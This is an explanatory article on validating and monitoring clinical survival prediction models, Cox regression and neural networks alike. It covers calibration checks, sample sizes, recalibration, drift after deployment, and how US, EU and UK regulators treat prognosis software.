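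They argue that good ranking does not guarantee accurate probabilities, especially in networks trained only to rank. This is their reply to the objection that the C-index works well for comparing methods because it does not depend on the baseline hazard and usually improves along with other measures. The objection is even weaker for a hospital, because a wrong baseline hazard is one of the most likely errors in a model from elsewhere. They also argue that censoring can distort scores differently for models that make different assumptions about it, in reply to the objection that it distorts every model's score in the same way and so leaves comparisons fair.

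da Silva and Alvares tested the argument outside medicine by rebuilding published models for hard-drive failures, loan defaults and users leaving websites. The C-index and the integrated Brier score ranked the models identically for hard drives and websites. For loans they disagreed, but there were only two models to compare, so this could be chance. The evidence on calibration was stronger, because all seven models failed D-calibration. The main hard-drive model had a C-index of 0.96, yet it predicted that 12.4% of drives would fail within three years when 14.6% did, even in the data used to build it.

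These results support keeping the C-index and reporting other measures alongside it. *Smooth Concordance Metrics for Survival Models* argues that the C-index often severely understates how useful a model would be for clinical decisions.

### Test the finished model elsewhere and later

External validation should use the model exactly as the hospital would receive it, including its baseline hazard. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding*, a study of infections of the heart lining, estimated the coefficients and baseline from patients diagnosed in 2008–2017 and applied both unchanged to patients diagnosed in 2018–2026. Re-estimating the baseline before the test would have hidden any change in the overall level of risk. A model needs a test in a later period, which can detect the effects of new treatments, and a test in another hospital, which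 can detect differences in patients, laboratories and record-keeping.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the prognosis of epithelial ovarian cancer patients based on deep learning*, trained four models on 7,632 American patients and tested the models on 3,270 other patients from the same database and on 116 patients from a hospital in Dalian, China.

| Model | C-index, American test patients | C-index, Dalian patients |
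|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.711 | 0.664 |
| DeepSurv | 0.715 | 0.672 |
| DeepHit | 0.712 | 0.661 |
| Random survival forest | 0.709 | 0.634 |

Judged on the American test alone, the four models would have seemed almost interchangeable. In Dalian, performance fell most for the forest and by similar amounts for DeepSurv and Cox regression. DeepSurv's lead over Cox regression there was only 0.008, too small to mean much with 116 patients, although Li and colleagues call DeepSurv the best model in both groups. Cox regression was slightly ahead in Dalian on another measure of ranking, the AUC at five years (0.761 against 0.756).

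The C-indexes may have been lower because the Dalian patients differed from the American training patients, rather than because the models had learned the wrong effects. About 96% of the Dalian patients had advanced cancer (stage III or IV), compared with 64% of the training patients. Stage was the most important covariate in the Cox model, but it does little to rank patients when nearly all of them have advanced cancer. Treatment or record-keeping also differed, since 66% of the Dalian patients had no recorded chemotherapy, compared with 17% of the training patients.

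### Check calibration at each visit and horizon

For each landmark time $s$ and horizon $w$, the analyst selects the test patients who are still at risk at $s$ and compares their average predicted risk with the risk observed by $s+w$. If other events can prevent the event of interest, the observed risk is

$$\hat F(s,w)=\sum_{s<t_i\le s+w}\hat S(t_i^-)\,\frac{d_i}{n_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of patients who have the event of interest at time $t_i$, $n_i$ is the number still at risk, and $\hat S(t_i^-)$ is the estimated probability of having no event of any kind between $s$ and $t_i$. The formula is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. In the earlier kidney failure example, it gives the correct two-year risk of 15%.

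The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is the observed risk divided by the average predicted risk, and it should be close to 1. A single ratio pooled across all visits can hide large errors. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 20% both for 1,000 patients at their first visit and for the 500 still at risk at year three. If 160 patients die within the prediction horizon after the first visit and 140 die within it after year three, the pooled ratio is exactly 1. But the separate ratios are 0.8 and 1.4, so the model overestimates risk at the first visit and underestimates it at year three.

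Even the ratio at one landmark can hide errors among patients at higher or lower risk, so the hospital also needs a calibration plot for each landmark. Gao and colleagues drew such plots for one of their best models and found that it underestimated risks between 2% and 7% in the first days and overestimated risks above 5% later.

Confidence intervals must account for patients who appear at several landmarks. For this reason, *Prognostic Modeling Integrating RAS and SMAD4 Status*, a study of advanced bowel cancer, used a bootstrap that resampled whole patients instead of separate visits. It assessed calibration 12, 24, 36 and 48 months after each landmark. Intervals and plots are more informative than a passed calibration test, which is weak evidence of good calibration if most patients have censored follow-up.

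The hospital should repeat these checks by sex, age, ethnic group and clinic, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the groups are combined. Each group needs enough events for its own check.

### Have enough events

Without censoring, the standard error of the logarithm of the O/E ratio is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{d}},$$

where $p$ is the observed risk and $d$ is the number of events. The table shows the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 1 when the risk is 20%. Censoring makes the intervals wider.

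| Events | 95% confidence interval for the O/E ratio |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70–1.42 |
| 100 | 0.84–1.19 |
| 200 | 0.88–1.13 |
| 400 | 0.92–1.09 |

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Later researchers found this too low for some models. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculated the sample needed to validate a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Estimating the O/E ratio required 182 events, but estimating the calibration slope required 408. In their simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, calibration curves based on 100 events differed from one another by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range. With 408 events, they differed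 by 5 to 15 points.

No simple formula gives the sample size needed to validate a survival model, so Riley and colleagues recommend simulating validation studies with the expected follow-up and censoring. The required sample can be large when the event is rare. *Development and Validation of Multivariable Prediction Models for In-Hospital Death* gives a calculated sample size of 13,751 patients, including 798 deaths, for validating predictions of 30-day risk of death after hip fracture surgery.

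A hospital that updates its predictions needs enough events at every landmark, not just in total. If only 25 patients have the event after year four, even a perfectly calibrated model could appear to be wrong by 30 or 40% (first row of the table). Pooling data from several hospitals may be the only way to check late predictions.

### Calculate net benefit at the treatment threshold

Calibration matters most near the risk at which doctors change treatment. If they treat everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold $p_t$, the net benefit is

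$$NB=\frac{\text{treated patients who would have the event}}{n}-\frac{\text{treated patients who would not}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

A treatment threshold of 20% means that doctors consider one missed event as bad as four unnecessary treatments, so each unnecessary treatment counts a quarter as much as a missed event. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients will have the event. A well-calibrated model puts 300 patients above the threshold, including 120 who will have the event, for a net benefit of 0.120 − 0.180 × 0.25 = 0.075. Another model ranks the patients identically but overestimates their risks, so it puts 600 above the threshold, including 170 who will have the event. Its net benefit is 0.170 − 0.430 × 0.25 = 0.063. Treating everyone or no one gives a net benefit of zero in this example.

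Riley and colleagues advise researchers to set the risk threshold with clinicians and patients, based on the harms and benefits of treatment. When follow-up is censored, the analyst uses a Kaplan–Meier or Aalen–Johansen curve to estimate the number of events among patients above the threshold.

### Recalibrate before refitting

If the model ranks local patients well but its risks are too high or too low, the simplest correction multiplies every patient's cumulative hazard by the same number:

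$$H_{\text{new}}(t\mid x)=c\,H(t\mid x),\qquad c=\frac{\sum_i\delta_i}{\sum_i H(t_i\mid x_i)}.$$

The factor $c$ is the number of local deaths divided by the number the model expected, given each patient's follow-up time. With 60 deaths and 120 expected, $c=0.5$. A patient with a predicted risk of 19% has a cumulative hazard of 0.21. Multiplying this by $c$ gives 0.105, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. If the timing of deaths has also changed, the analyst can apply Breslow's estimator to the local patients while keeping the original hazard ratios. This re-estimates the whole baseline but requires more deaths.

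Another correction changes how far apart the patients' risks are:

$$h_{\text{new}}(t\mid x)=h_0^{*}(t)\exp(b\,\eta).$$

Here $\eta$ is the original prognostic index, $h_0^{*}$ is a new baseline hazard, and $b$ is the calibration slope. The analyst estimates $b$ by fitting a Cox model with $\eta$ as its only covariate to the local patients. For the overfitted network that doubled every log hazard ratio, $b$ would be 0.5, which would turn hazard ratios of 4 and 0.25 back into 2 and 0.5. If individual covariates have gained or lost importance, neither correction is enough and the hospital has to refit the model.

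DeepSurv can use both formulas, with the network's output in place of $\eta$. Nnet-survival and DeepHit have no separate baseline, but an analyst can adjust their hazards $h_k$ in each interval $k$:

$$\log\frac{h_k^{\text{new}}}{1-h_k^{\text{new}}}=a_k+b\log\frac{h_k}{1-h_k}.$$

For DeepHit, $h_k$ is the predicted probability of the event in interval $k$ divided by the predicted probability of surviving to the start of that interval. With $b=1$ and $a_k=\log 0.5$, an interval hazard of 0.20 becomes 0.11. Estimating a separate $a_k$ for each interval requires events in every interval, so a small hospital might have to use one value for all of them.

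| Correction | Cox regression | DeepSurv | Nnet-survival, DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | Rescale or re-estimate the baseline | Same as Cox | Shift the interval hazards |
| Spread of risks | Multiply the prognostic index by $b$ | Multiply the network's output by $b$ | Multiply the log odds of each hazard by $b$ |
| Individual effects | Refit the coefficients | Retrain the network | Retrain the network |

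Recalibrating a network that has no separate baseline is only slightly harder than recalibrating a Cox model. The difference is larger for refitting, because a Cox model may have ten coefficients to re-estimate and a network thousands of weights. Tabular foundation models such as SurvICL are an exception, because an analyst can update them with a newer table of patients without retraining.

Refitting is often unnecessary. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* reports that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death changed significantly over a decade in Polish intensive care units. Yet the changes partly cancelled out, so when the researchers tested a model on a later period, its calibration slope stayed near 1 and only the overall level of risk was wrong. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that refitting on a small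 new dataset can cause overfitting, because it discards what the model learned from the old data. A review of models for acute kidney injury, *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, suggests that local recalibration and a small number of covariates help a model work elsewhere more than a complex architecture does. The hospital should test any corrected model on patients whose data were not used to produce it.

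### Watch for drift after deployment

A model that passes validation can still become inaccurate as patients and treatments change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, became less accurate across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

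*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) is the best-known comparison of drift in regression and neural networks, though it is now old. It followed seven models trained on 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals. Over the next nine years, all seven ranked patients about as well as before but overestimated risk. The overestimation grew steadily in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

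The advantage may have come more from penalties and flexibility than from the network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also compared models for death within 30 days, and found that a logistic regression with a ridge penalty drifted about as little as the random forest. But in a more recent study of hospital readmissions by Iwagami and colleagues, logistic regression stayed well calibrated in later periods, while deep networks underestimated the risk of high-risk patients, according to the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*. All these models predicted yes-or-no outcomes, so the results are only indirect evidence about Cox regression and neural survival models, and a hospital should monitor whichever of the two it uses.

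A five-year risk predicted today can't be fully checked for five years. The hospital can compare the model's one-year risks with observed deaths much sooner, although this tests only the first year of the survival curve. It can also monitor the model's input data. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Calibration often worsened before discrimination did, and missing or delayed inputs were an early sign of trouble. For the kidney model, a sudden rise in missing creatinine values should prompt a check that week rather than at the next annual review.

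### When the prediction changes the outcome

Monitoring becomes misleading if doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of death. Doctors then start treating everyone whose predicted risk is above 20% with a drug that halves the risk. Now 15 of the 100 patients die instead of 30, and the model seems to overestimate their risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model, the predicted risk for similar patients falls to 15%, which is below the treatment threshold. Doctors stop prescribing them the drug, and deaths rise back to 30 in every 100.

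A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. Without it, these patients die even earlier, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slow-growing tumours and improves the model's discrimination.

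van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this can occur in a simplified setting with two groups of patients, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If they used to treat no one and now treat those at high risk, better discrimination after deployment means that the treatment did harm, and worse discrimination means that it helped. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes at all, so it was useless for choosing treatment. Real hospitals are more complicated, but even there a change in accuracy doesn't by itself show whether patients are better off.

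The hospital should therefore store every prediction with the treatment that followed. Analysts can use these records to try to estimate what the risk would have been under the original treatment policy, if the recorded covariates explain why some patients received treatment and others did not. To find out whether the model helps patients, the hospital needs to compare outcomes with and without it, ideally by randomly choosing which clinics see the predictions first.

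## What do reporting standards and regulators require?

No reporting standard or regulator requires all the checks described above. Reporting standards specify what researchers should publish about a model, and journals decide whether to enforce them. Regulators decide whether a company may sell the model as a medical device. A model can satisfy both even if no one has checked its calibration at a patient's later visits.

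### What researchers should report

The main reporting standard is *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. It covers both regression and machine learning, and it replaced a 2015 version designed mainly for regression. It was still current in 2026, when a journal published *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), a tool for scoring how completely studies follow it.

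Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should define the outcome and its time horizon, state how and when they measured each covariate, and justify the study size. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for important patient groups. They should also describe the full model in enough detail for others to calculate a new patient's risk. A Cox study doesn't meet this last requirement if it publishes hazard ratios without the baseline survival curve, an omission that Royston and Altman criticized in 2013. For a neural network, researchers would normally have to provide the program itself.

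Foundation models fit the checklist less well because Collins and colleagues did not consider them when they wrote it. A model such as SurvICL needs a table of past patients every time it makes a prediction, so another hospital could not reproduce a risk estimate from the published weights alone.

TRIPOD+AI covers only reporting. A study can follow every item and still describe a badly built model.

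### What reviewers should judge

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging whether a study was done well, and it replaces a 2019 version. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. The two sets are separate because a badly built model can still be tested carefully, which can give a trustworthy estimate of how poor it is, and a careless test can make any model look good. Reviewers answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no". A "no" is a warning, and the reviewer decides how serious it is.

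| Issue | TRIPOD+AI: researchers report | PROBAST+AI: reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Censoring | End of follow-up and a summary of its length | Whether the analysis handled censored patients appropriately |
| Calibration | All performance measures and plots, with calibration as an example | Whether the performance measures were appropriate, with calibration as an example |
| Repeated measurements | How and when each covariate was measured | Whether each covariate is available when doctors use the model |
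| Model updating | Any recalibration, the updated model and its performance | The updated model, using the development questions |

PROBAST+AI has a question about censoring, whereas the main TRIPOD+AI checklist doesn't mention censoring by name. The neural network that Li, Sperrin and colleagues tested on English patients would get a "no" on that question, because it counted censored patients as free of disease.

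Neither tool mentions repeated measurements, but some of their questions still reveal common errors. A model that needs a patient's future creatinine values fails the question about available covariates. Moons and colleagues also ask whether researchers avoided data leakage, and they define test data as containing none of the training patients. A study that trains on a patient's early visits and tests on her later ones breaks that rule.

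The larger gap is that a study could satisfy both tools with one calibration plot for all visits combined, where errors at different visits can cancel out. Neither tool covers how many patients were still at risk at each landmark time, or why some patients had more visits than others. Until someone extends the tools, researchers could apply the existing items separately at each landmark.

### When prognosis software is a medical device in the United States

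An American law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes, this version replaced the one from 2022 on 6 January 2026. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four conditions:

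- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
- It supports the decisions of health professionals.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

Some of the models in earlier sections would be devices in clinical use because they analyze images. The cancer networks that Ghawami audited use microscope images, and tdCoxSNN can use photographs of the retina. Models that use repeated measurements are harder to classify. Creatinine results from separate clinic visits look like ordinary medical information, while a continuous heart recording is a signal. Data that a network reads from intensive care monitors every few minutes are closer to a signal.

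The fourth condition is easier for Cox regression to meet, because a doctor can see from ten published coefficients why a patient's risk is high but can't see this from thousands of network weights. The condition, quoted in full in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concerns what the professional can review, whatever the statistical method. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence. A Cox model can therefore be a device too, for example if it gives risks directly to patients. Software for patients and their carers generally counts as a device, according to the training organisation CITI Program.

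*Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the FDA has also relaxed enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. A five-year risk of death is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask the FDA before relying on this policy.

Rules written for companies are a poor fit for hospitals that build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

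### American guidance on validation and monitoring

If the software is a device that needs FDA authorisation, the manufacturer must submit evidence before selling it. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, an FDA draft from January 2025, gives the most detailed advice on that evidence. It recommends that manufacturers test the model on data independent of the training data, report results for subgroups of patients, and plan how they will monitor performance after release. It also includes an example model card, which is a short description of a model's purpose, data and performance.

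The FDA's draft guidance contains nonbinding recommendations and is labelled "Not for Implementation". It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the following 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Manufacturers still have a legal duty to show that a device is safe and effective.

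### Planned updates

Recalibrating an authorised model changes the device, and a significant change normally needs a new application. A manufacturer can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in the original application. The plan describes future changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and an assessment of its risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes "without submitting a new marketing application for each covered change" (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

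Updating a patient's estimated risk with a new creatinine value does not require a plan, because the weights that turn measurements into a risk stay the same.

Recalibration suits a plan because the manufacturer can specify it precisely. For the kidney model, the plan might allow the manufacturer to rescale the cumulative hazard once a year, using at least 400 recent deaths. It might then require a test on separate patients and limit how far observed and predicted deaths may differ at each landmark. The plan would also have to account for patients whom doctors treated because of the predictions, since their better outcomes would distort a simple recalibration.

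Retraining could also fall under a plan if the model's intended use stays the same and the plan specifies the new data, the training procedure and the tests. It is harder to control because a retrained network can give individual patients quite different risk estimates even if its average accuracy hardly changes. A sensible plan would therefore limit how many patients the update can move across the treatment threshold. Predicting kidney failure instead of death would change the model's intended use and would almost certainly need a new application.

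### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 lists prediction and prognosis among the purposes that make software a medical device. It has no general exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. If doctors use the predicted risk to choose treatment, the software normally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. The manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence once the device is in use.

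An AI device that needs a notified body is also a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. The negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, left this classification in place, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The negotiators exempted machinery from direct application of the Act but did not give medical devices a comparable exemption, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*.

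The Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties. It is Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems such as credit scoring. For regulated products, which include medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Until August 2028, the kidney network needs to meet the device rules but not the Act's high-risk duties.

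After that date it must meet both. The Act adds requirements for training data, automatic records of the system's operation, human oversight and accuracy. Manufacturers must include the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, but the Act does not specify which metrics. In principle a manufacturer could report only a C-index and leave out calibration.

The choice between Cox regression and a neural network may matter more here than in the United States. A trained neural network clearly counts as an AI system under the Act. It is debatable whether a Cox model with fixed, published coefficients does. If it doesn't, only device law applies to it.

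The AI Act also has a provision similar to the American change control plan. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment do not trigger a new one. But device law has its own test of whether a change is significant, so the notified body may still have to approve a recalibration that the AI Act would allow without a new assessment. This overlap may end, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The proposal was still pending when Taylor Wessing described it in mid-2026.

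### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and prognosis software that counts as a medical device falls under the general device rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is still considering what the rules for medical AI should be, according to its page *Regulation of AI in healthcare*.

Most of the proposals so far concern what happens after approval. In June 2026 the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reported on AI Airlock, the regulator's programme for trying out approaches to medical AI. Its main recommendations include clear guidance on change control plans. A national commission that advises the government published recommendations in September. According to HTN, a health technology news site, the commission found that the current framework does not easily allow manufacturers to plan changes in advance, and it suggested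 authorising some products in stages, starting with hospitals equipped to supervise them. The commission also wants more oversight after deployment and a way for the public to look up a particular device's safety information, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. These recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

### One network under three sets of rules

Suppose a company wants to sell a neural network for people with kidney disease that updates each patient's five-year risk of death at every visit. The table applies if the network counts as a device in all three places and needs authorisation in the United States.

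| Authority | Requires | Recommends | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale; a new application for significant changes outside an authorised plan | Independent test data, subgroup results and monitoring, in a draft | Calibration at each visit; number of events at each landmark |
| European Union | Clinical evaluation and surveillance after sale; from August 2028, also stated accuracy, automatic records and human oversight | Evidence of technical and clinical performance, in official guidance | Which accuracy measures to use; calibration at each visit |
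| United Kingdom | Clinical evidence and surveillance after sale | No settled guidance yet on planned changes to AI | Calibration at each visit; how to authorise planned recalibration |

None of the three sets a minimum standard of calibration or says at which landmark times a manufacturer must test a model. An individual reviewer can still ask for this evidence. The evidence has to support the intended use, so a company that sells a model for use at every visit has a weak case if it tested the model only at first visits. But the reviewer has to notice the problem, and two reviewers could reasonably ask for different tests. The company could avoid this uncertainty by submitting a calibration plot for each landmark time, with the numbers of patients and events used to make it.

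### What an authorised product's results show

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorised in April 2024, estimates a hospital patient's risk of having or developing sepsis within 24 hours and places the patient in one of four risk categories. In *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues (2024) reported an AUC of 0.81 in an external validation. The likelihood ratio rose from 0.1 in the lowest category to 8.3 in the highest, so patients with sepsis were 8.3 times as likely as other patients to fall into the highest category.

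These figures show good discrimination, but the proportion of patients in the highest category who have sepsis also depends on how common sepsis is at each hospital. If the likelihood ratio stays at 8.3, that proportion is 67% where a fifth of the tested patients have sepsis and 48% where a tenth do. A hospital that wants to act on a particular probability therefore has to check calibration on its own patients, even if the product is already authorised.
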